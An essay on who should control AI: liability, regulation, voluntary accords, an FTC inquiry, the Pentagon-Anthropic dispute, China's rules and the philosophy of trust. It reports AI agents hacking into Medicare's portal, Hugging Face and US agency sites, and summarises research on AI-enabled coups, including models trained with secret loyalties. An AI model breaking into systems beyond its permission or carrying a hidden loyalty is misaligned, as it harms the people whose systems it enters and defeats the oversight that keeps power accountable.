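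Liability law protects outsiders because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful with everyone, and no official has to understand how its models work. But relying on it has three problems. First, victims have to show that the AI caused their loss, and Vallor told the Senate that many cannot afford to try. Second, a company can pay only what it owns and is insured for, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Third, compensation comes too late for anyone who has died. Vallor recommends stronger liability, along with independent audits and assessments before a system goes into use. Legislatures and courts write liability rules, so strengthening those rules is a way of exercising political control.

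Vallor blames democratic governments rather than the companies. She told the senators that if a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she blames the owner who failed to leash it. In her view, companies follow the incentives that the law gives them, and governments have failed to provide good ones.

### Whether governments can do better

Governments have brought dangerous technologies under control before. In the nineteenth century, American steamboats often exploded, and in many cases experts could not fully explain why. The federal government began to regulate them in 1838 and kept adjusting the rules until they worked. Aeroplanes crashed often in the 1960s. Regulators made manufacturers cooperate and rewarded investment in safety, and flying became far safer while aircraft became faster and more efficient. A drug company cannot sell a new heart medicine without independent tests. Vallor concludes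 from cases like these that the United States has the capacity to govern AI and lacks only the political will.

These precedents are less reassuring about timing, since Vallor acknowledges that the first steamboat laws did not work well and that a culture of safety took decades to establish. Regulators learned from each explosion and crash, but they could not learn from a disaster that nobody survived. The precedents are therefore most useful if AI is a normal technology whose failures are limited. If its failures could be worse, the closest precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments control through treaties and by keeping the weapons for themselves.

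In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer, an opponent of heavy technology regulation, attacks Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government should own half of each large AI company. He also criticises milder plans for the state to take shares in the companies or a cut of their profits. He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which many companies try different things and customers show which of them work. A government that owned AI companies, in his view, would have to pick the winners and would probably protect its investments from competition. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech, since people increasingly get information from AI.

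This is a strong case against public ownership, but Thierer accepts some political control. He would address the risks of AI through broad-based taxes and general regulations. In the terms used here, such rules direct AI development without taking it over. He and Vallor mainly disagree about how strict the rules should be.

Critics also doubt that officials know enough to regulate AI. AI companies employ many of the best researchers and hold most of the information about their models, and a regulator that depends on them for both may approve whatever they propose. This is a serious problem if the regulator has to prove a model is dangerous before it can act. Drug regulators avoid it by requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug is safe and effective, and refusing approval when the evidence is poor. An AI regulator would need experts to judge such evidence, but it would not have to know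 more about a model than the people who built it. If the developers could not show that a model was under control, the regulator would have a good reason to refuse approval.

The consequences of refusal depend partly on what other countries do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing down AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Vallor replies that new AI techniques do not stay secret for long and that the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep AI under tight control. Her reply is reasonable, but a country that slows down alone still takes a risk.

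In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% of voters thought it important to stay ahead of China. But when a Fox News poll made voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Rivalry with China is an argument about what a government should decide. A parliament that heard all the evidence and voted to speed up AI development would be exercising political control just as much as one that voted for a pause.

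A harder problem for the fourth premise is that many people do not trust the politicians who would be in charge. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%) to do the better job. The Dutch scandal shows that such doubts can be justified. Even if governments could not control powerful AI, however, companies' power would still be illegitimate under the first three premises, and the only remaining solution would be for nobody to have that power.

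### Limits on majorities

Masley's example of a Catholic town voting on a mosque is part of a broader argument about what people mean by "democratic". In a pluralist democracy, as he describes it, people with very different beliefs all have some control over how they are governed, and none can force the others to live by their values. In a "homogenizing" democracy, the majority supposedly knows what is right and may impose it on everyone else. He suspects that many people who call AI undemocratic mean the second kind without realising it.

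Masley's main example is the claim that "no one is asking for" data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, so many people are asking for data centres, at least indirectly. Masley thinks that activists who ignore these users are deciding in advance whose wishes count as the people's. He also doubts that activists would like the result if the public could vote on a chatbot's values. An AI that matched the views of the median American would be unsure about evolution and probably more conservative overall than the activists.

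The AI Policy Institute's poll supports his suspicion of anyone who claims to speak for the people, because the majority's apparent preference depended heavily on how the options were written. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. A campaigner could quote the first figure as a public mandate for a ban, although most of the same voters preferred something milder. Similarly, support for keeping data centres out of the local area fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules instead of with none.

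Even a majority whose wishes are clear can dominate a minority. Pettit also sees this as a danger, for the same reason he objects to the kind master. The Muslims in Masley's town would need their neighbours' goodwill to practise their religion. The first premise therefore applies to governments as well as companies. Democratic control has to come with rights that a majority cannot vote away, and with courts or other independent bodies where people can challenge decisions.

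Rights do not settle every case. About 72% of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. Neighbours are entitled to object if a data centre raises their electricity bills, but they have a weaker case if they simply dislike what other people do with chatbots. Masley thinks most of the horror stories about data centres turn out to be wrong when checked, and that people use these stories to control behaviour they disapprove of. A planning authority could at least check the facts of each case and require objectors to show some harm to themselves.

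Masley does not apply this argument to the most dangerous AI, just as he would not apply it to nuclear weapons. He also worries that AI could weaken democracy by making ordinary people less necessary. Today the powerful depend on other people's work, which gives them a reason to respect what voters want. If AI did most of the work, that reason would be weaker.

### AI in the hands of the state

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. Anyone who wants to do so has always needed help from many people, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse. In December 2024, for example, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and members of parliament got into the building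 and voted down the decree within hours. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to agree.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Somebody with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone while it worked for one person. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning, and could use it to overpower the institutions meant to restrain them.

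A company executive could do some of these things as well as a president could, so the argument supports the premise that powerful AI needs outside control. But it raises the question of who should exercise that control. If a government merged the leading AI companies into a single national project, one group of people would have sole access to the best models and control over how they were trained. This would be political control in the fullest sense, but voters might be unable to take that control back.

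The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on AI that does not yet exist. Today's models cannot replace an army, and a plotter would also need AI that reliably followed orders. Developers are having trouble building AI that does, which might make a coup harder but is a poor safeguard. Less dramatic abuses of power need less advanced technology. A government that used AI to monitor critics or process arrests would need fewer officials, leaving fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

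Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They do not conclude that governments should stay away from AI, and political control over it can likewise be divided among institutions. For example, a ministry might use AI while an independent regulator inspects it, a court can order the ministry to stop, and parliament has its own technical staff to explain what is happening. This is slower than giving one person the authority to act, and in an emergency the delay could be harmful. But concentrating control in a single office would recreate the unchecked power that political control was meant to prevent.

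### What kind of control the argument supports

These objections leave a narrower conclusion. When AI exposes people to grave risk or determines important parts of their lives that they cannot avoid, public institutions must be able to permit, direct and halt it, and the people affected must be able to vote out the leaders of those institutions. The institutions must also respect individual rights, and none of them may command the most capable AI unless others can stop it.

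The argument goes further than weak democratic control because it covers private companies. It doesn't require the state to own AI, and it leaves most everyday products to companies and their customers. It also doesn't depend on believing that the risk of extinction is high. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can accept the argument and favour rules like those for medicines, while someone more worried may want a pause. They would disagree about how governments should use their powers but could agree that governments need them.

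The timing of government control matters more for the most capable models than for most other products. A government can order a company to stop selling a chatbot, but it cannot undo a theft of personal data by an AI agent. Inspecting models just before they go on sale would not be enough either. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would mean that only the companies had access to the most powerful AI. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A law that applied only to products on the market would not cover such a model.

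## Control by companies and governments that do not answer to the public

In September 2026, US President Donald Trump got six companies to sign a safety pledge, a federal agency revealed it was investigating two of them, and a court upheld the Defense Department's decision to label one of them a security risk. In November, after talks with Trump, China's government called for AI to stay under human control. Each time, somebody exercised control over AI or claimed to. How democratic that control was depends on the five questions about who decides and who can hold them to account.

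### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the executives signed the accord at a White House lunch on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but here it is Trump's new name for AI in general. He signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the order defines it exactly as US law already defines artificial intelligence.

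Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
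3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The scheme has merits. It covers training, so it would apply to a model that a company kept for its own use, and it separates the people who run the safeguards from the people who check them. But the reports stay inside the company. Zuckerberg explained that the committee is part of each company's own board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be.

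Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

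Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay the auditors who check their accounts each year, but the law requires those audits, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does the job badly. A company that signed the accord could choose a lenient evaluator, or ignore a strict one, without anyone outside the company finding out.

OpenAI's recent conduct shows why it matters who receives the reports. In June 2026 one of its agents broke into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a list of incidents it published. Other OpenAI agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial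 markets. OpenAI missed those intrusions, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found them.

The accord might have helped with part of this. Months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, employees had warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An internal checking team that reported to the board would have given employees a way to raise such warnings without going through the managers responsible for the schedule. But the accord would not have required the board to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion once it knew.

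The pledge could gain some legal force indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might face a similar charge. But the commitments are so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

Other voluntary schemes have followed. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to ten principles for responsible development. A British foundation had drafted the principles after King Charles III invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland. A proposal from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange, would do more to fill the gap in the White House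 accord. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, 2026) describes standards that would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on a company's AI risk policies and safeguards. However, an exchange can impose such rules only on companies that do business with it, and a company that disliked them could list its shares elsewhere.

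### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("frontier" means the most capable models). It began as a proposal for something closer to public regulation. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it polices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that, under the plan, developers would submit a model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

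The Trump administration was soon considering its own version, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials drafted an executive order. The effort then stalled, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information. Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

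So the three companies went ahead alone. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes their planned standards body as a second choice after federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed the joint work in mid-September (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, Digital Journal, 2026), and the companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors.

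Much is undecided, including who may join and whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre. The planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to those competitors, who would have little part in writing standards that might later apply to them.

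The companies say they are following FINRA's example, but Austin objects that they have left out the part that makes FINRA work. A brokerage firm that deals with the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel it. The SEC, a public agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Congress created the SEC and can change its powers. FINRA therefore answers indirectly to voters, through the SEC and Congress. The Standards Authority would have no public agency above it, and under present law a company that refused to join, or left after a bad result, could still release its models.

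There is a serious argument for letting the AI industry do much of its own oversight. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier holds that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging whether companies' remedies are adequate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Public funding is also limited. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Companies take part in the federal tests voluntarily. But a small budget is at least as good a reason to enlarge the public agency as to let companies examine themselves.

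The Council on Foreign Relations sees the bond ratings issued before the 2008 financial crisis as the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA tries to limit industry influence with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time. The Council's experts would go further and fund the work of defining "safe" entirely from outside the industry. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only the dangers companies and security agencies fear and neglected jobs, privacy and inequality.

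Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, draws a similar lesson from finance and accepts self-regulatory bodies only as one part of AI regulation. This is the most reasonable position in the dispute, because industry specialists can write a better hacking test than a parliament can, but their expertise gives them no authority to decide how much risk other people should run or what should happen to a company that fails the test.

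Placing the Standards Authority under the SEC would therefore be an improvement, but a smaller one than it once would have been. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now allows the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Because voters elect the president, this makes the agencies more accountable to the public in one way, but a regulator may now be only as independent as the president allows.

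### Threats and subpoenas

In mid-September 2026, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the idea two days later, telling journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). According to Austin, he also threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

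On 19 September, Trump announced a government "AI Force". *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* notes that this put him at odds with growing public scepticism about AI.

Competition law makes such threats somewhat credible. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be forming an illegal cartel, and for weeks the companies have called this risk the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. In the accord, Trump approved regular meetings at which the companies would set safety standards. Austin thinks this approval looks like an informal exemption from competition law, which the administration could withdraw if the companies used the meetings to agree on a slowdown. A company deciding whether to delay a dangerous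 model would then have to guess how the president might react, because Congress has passed no exemption it could rely on.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, attended the signing. The next morning he revealed that his agency had opened an inquiry weeks earlier into AI's possible harm to consumers. The inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) also noted how closely the announcement followed the accord. Days later Trump appointed Ferguson to the new task force, by then called the "Super Intelligence Force", which manages the government's relationship with the companies Ferguson is investigating.

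The latest reported step is the FTC's issuing of subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information, to OpenAI and Anthropic over their safety incidents. The news broke on 15 October (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

Unlike the accord, the inquiry relies on powers that Congress gave a public agency. The agency is demanding documents about the companies' failures, and a company can go to court if it thinks the demand is improper. But Austin suspects that the administration also wants a threat it can use later, and cites an FTC official who said "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." An agency that has already taken a side in the race is poorly placed to judge whether companies are moving too fast.

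Both accounts could be true. The FTC's later conduct should help settle the matter, especially whether it publishes its findings and whether it treats a company that delays a model as fairly as one that rushes. Until then, outsiders have little evidence beyond what the officials choose to tell them.

Trump has described a still less formal kind of control. In a television interview on 8 November, he said there had been a report that a leader at a major AI company was "doing something bad with AI", and that a warning about jail changed the person's behaviour. He named neither the person nor the company, and EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) cautions that the story is unconfirmed. If the story is true, Trump or someone acting for him stopped something at an AI company with a phone call. The warning may have been justified, but no court,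 legislator or voter could check whether it was lawful or was given only because someone had annoyed the president.

Trump's supporters can fairly say that winning an election gives him a better claim to direct AI policy than Altman or Amodei has. But an election authorises a president only to use the powers of the office, which other institutions limit. If a rule exists only in the president's mind, companies and citizens cannot know it in advance, so they cannot obey it, contest it or campaign to change it.

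### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A longer dispute turns on whether an AI company may set conditions on what the armed forces do with its models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect the government from suppliers whose products could endanger its systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with different results under different laws:

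- **August 2026:** A federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- **25 September 2026:** A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under another law, by two votes to one.
- **13 October 2026:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

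The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument has some merit. An AI developer shapes how a model behaves and may be able to alter it later, whereas a rifle manufacturer cannot change a rifle once a soldier is carrying it. An army that relied on the model would want to be sure that it would not stop working during an operation because the developer disapproved.

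Every AI developer can influence its models, so the risk would be much the same even with a supplier that had accepted all the government's terms. Such a supplier might do more harm, since it could conceal its intentions. Anthropic differed in that it had openly asked for limits, and the California court's finding of retaliation addresses that point. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can have a genuine security concern and still be punishing a critic.

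The best argument for the government starts from the principle that elected leaders control the armed forces. If Anthropic could use its terms to decide which weapons the country uses, a few executives would hold a veto over defence policy, and voters could not remove them. Even if those executives are right about surveillance, they might be wrong about the next issue. A supplier with different views might refuse to let the army use its model to defend an ally. People who object to private companies making decisions for the public are being inconsistent if they welcome such a decision because they agree with it.

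Anthropic's best argument is that it wanted only to decline certain work, not to govern anyone, and that the government remained free to buy from a competitor. The executive branch also demanded freedom from restrictions although Congress had not debated and approved the use of AI for mass surveillance. If Congress had done so, a company that refused to help would have been resisting a public decision. The possibility that AI could help a leader seize power strengthens the company's case, since a supplier's refusal may matter more as software takes over the work of soldiers and officials.

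The Pentagon is entitled to choose suppliers that accept its terms, since nobody has a right to a defence contract. Punishing a company for stating its own terms is much harder to defend, and it would discourage others from raising objections that the public ought to hear. But Anthropic's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, because its limits bind the government only while Anthropic maintains them and the government needs Claude. Americans who may be under surveillance have no vote in the company, and a rival's model could do the same work.

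### China's demand for human control

Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". They may have agreed on little. Kornbluh quotes Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement released after the talks included this.

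The term "human control" does not specify which humans are in control. A police officer who reviews every alert from a camera network keeps it under human control, and so does a party official who decides whose faces it should look for. Requiring human control rules out a machine that nobody can stop, but it does not ensure that the people being filmed have any say.

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, take steps against discrimination and run a complaints system. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct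 the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

This provides much more of the four powers of political control than the White House accord does. Chinese officials can permit a service, direct how it behaves and halt it, and they receive information that American companies can keep private. They want similar power over AI exports. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source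 releases. A stricter draft could have done little about those releases, because no ministry can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

Several of the Chinese requirements would be unremarkable in a democracy, but the rules also oblige providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Communist Party and its officials decide what these terms cover. As a result, Chinese chatbots avoid discussing the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The state's effective control of the models keeps citizens from getting an answer about it.

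Defenders of the Chinese approach can point out that it is quick and works on companies that might outmanoeuvre a weaker state. It can also protect people, who can complain to the provider or the authorities if they receive abusive or false output. But the authorities choose which complaints to act on, and complaining about the authorities themselves is dangerous. The Dutch benefits scandal at least led to a parliamentary inquiry and the cabinet's resignation. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people responsible for a harmful system, and the state can prevent them from organising against it.

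### What each kind of control lacks

| | White House accord | FTC inquiry | Pentagon designation | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | Each company | The FTC's leadership | The Defense Department | Regulators under the Communist Party |
| **Who authorised them?** | The president endorsed the pledge; Congress did not vote on it | Congress, through general consumer law | Congress, through security laws; voters, by electing the president | The party and state, without competitive elections |
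| **To whom must they explain themselves?** | A committee of the company's own board | Congress and, if a company sues, the courts | Congress and, if a company sues, the courts | Higher officials |
| **Who can overrule them?** | The company's board | Courts, Congress and in practice the president | Courts, Congress and the president | The party leadership |
| **What can an affected person do?** | Sue under ordinary law, as one advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack | Complain to the FTC, but not make it act | Vote, or sue if they can show that the use harmed them | Complain to the provider or regulator |

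The American government already has much of what democratic control requires, such as elections, courts and a legislature that can demand answers. In these cases it mainly lacks specific rules. Congress has not said when a company must report a dangerous incident, who may stop a model, or whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance. Companies and the president have relied on promises and threats instead. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would supply some of the missing rules, and Congress could pass one without changing the system of government.

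China, by contrast, already has detailed rules and officials with the power to enforce them, so another AI law would not make its control of AI democratic. The people affected by the rules would first need to be free to criticise those officials and able to replace them.

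## What it means to trust AI, and whether AI can be trustworthy

Citizens who can question officials and vote them out of office do not need to trust them very much. The EU's goal of trustworthy AI is instead to have AI that is good enough to deserve people's trust. Some philosophers think this goal makes no sense because they believe nobody can trust a machine.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. People rely on something when they count on it to behave in a certain way. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. When people trust someone, according to Baier, they also depend on that person's good will towards them. They accept that the person could hurt them,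 but don't expect it. If it does happen, their trust has been betrayed, "or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often overlook the second half of that phrase and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal.

Trust and reliance often go together. Shoppers may rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoned food because poisonings are bad for profits, and also trust him not to want them hurt. Baier adds that people usually trust someone with a particular thing and leave them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if he meant well.

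Trust may not require good will. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* credits the philosopher Onora O'Neill with the objection that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will. The political scientist Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, he thought that people are trustworthy when they want to maintain their relationship with you, because that gives them a reason to treat your interests as partly their own. Critics reply that such a person is only reliable, not trustworthy.

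Hardin's theory fits companies better than Baier's does. The firm that makes a CV-ranking tool wants the supermarket chain to renew its contract, so it has a reason to look after the chain's interests. It doesn't need to maintain a relationship with the job applicants. The firm could therefore be trustworthy to the chain without being trustworthy to the applicants its product ranks.

Most of these philosophers, whatever they think about motives, agree that trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property. Trust, in the broad sense used here, means relying on someone or something to do what you expect when you could be harmed if they don't. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it.

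### Well-placed trust

People can trust the untrustworthy and distrust the trustworthy, so it is a mistake to aim simply for more trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that she wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each error. Investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine, wrongly believing it was more dangerous than measles, and left their children exposed to the disease.

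AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs can produce both errors. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, report that such systems match human specialists in tests and often beat them, but that some perform significantly worse on dark skin. Whether a doctor should trust one therefore depends on the patient:

| | The tool deserves trust | The tool does not deserve trust |
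|---|---|---|
| **The doctor trusts it** | The doctor follows its warning about a patient with light skin and catches a cancer early | The doctor accepts its all-clear for a patient with dark skin and misses a cancer |
| **The doctor does not trust it** | The doctor ignores a correct warning and misses a cancer | The doctor refuses to use it on patients with dark skin until its makers have improved it |

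The doctor can go wrong by accepting a worthless all-clear, which is misplaced trust, or by ignoring a good warning, which is misplaced mistrust. The doctor who refuses to use the tool on dark skin is right, although a survey would probably count the refusal as a lack of trust in AI.

Popularity is poor evidence that trust is well placed. O'Neill mocks the advertiser's claim that 50,000 people who eat a certain biscuit cannot be wrong. Popularity is even weaker evidence for chatbots, which can sound confident and warm whether or not they are right. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that designers aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance.

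This is awkward for the EU, which wants trustworthy AI partly so that more people will use AI, but should want people to avoid bad systems. The AI Act is more careful on this point than the Commission's speeches and strategies. As *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) observes, the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for how much people should trust it.

Placing trust well is hard because, as O'Neill says, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She suggests looking for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. A laboratory can measure an AI system's reliability and its competence at a task, but it is less obvious what investigating its motivation would mean.

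### The objection that only people can be trustworthy

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines. The week the Commission presented them, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts as *Expert commentary*. He wrote, "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)."

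Metzinger did not mean that AI is dangerous or bad at its job. He meant that calling it trustworthy is a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is. Zanotti and colleagues set out the usual argument in three steps:

1. Something can be trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has good will or honours moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
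3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the most detailed defence of this argument. It examines three theories of trust. On the rational theory, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you need. On the affective theory, you also expect them to act out of good will towards you. On the normative theory, you expect them to do what they ought to do, and you can blame them if they don't.

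AI easily passes the rational test, because people can have confidence in it, believe it is competent and be vulnerable if it fails. But Ryan thinks the rational theory describes only reliance, since it ignores why the other party acts. AI fails the affective test because nothing matters to it, so the thought that somebody is counting on it cannot motivate it. It fails the normative test because nobody can hold it morally responsible.

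Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani imagines needing to get his wife to hospital and ordering Johnny to drive through a red light, but Johnny refuses. Tavani feels let down, though he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its software left it no choice.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) reaches the same conclusion for different reasons in *AI & Global Governance*. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, and software is not a person's peer. She also thinks people should not need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that others can check it. When a driverless car kills someone, she writes, investigators know within a week what the car's sensors detected and why it acted as it did. They can then hold the manufacturer to account.

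Philosophers care about whether AI is called "trustworthy" because the word could affect who gets blamed when AI causes harm. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer might want to blame the car, which nobody can fine or imprison. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy makes this excuse sound more plausible. The danger would be small if people called AI trustworthy only in the sense that a good ladder is trustworthy, but they sometimes talk about AI as if it were somebody who could take the blame.

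### Trusting ropes and algorithms

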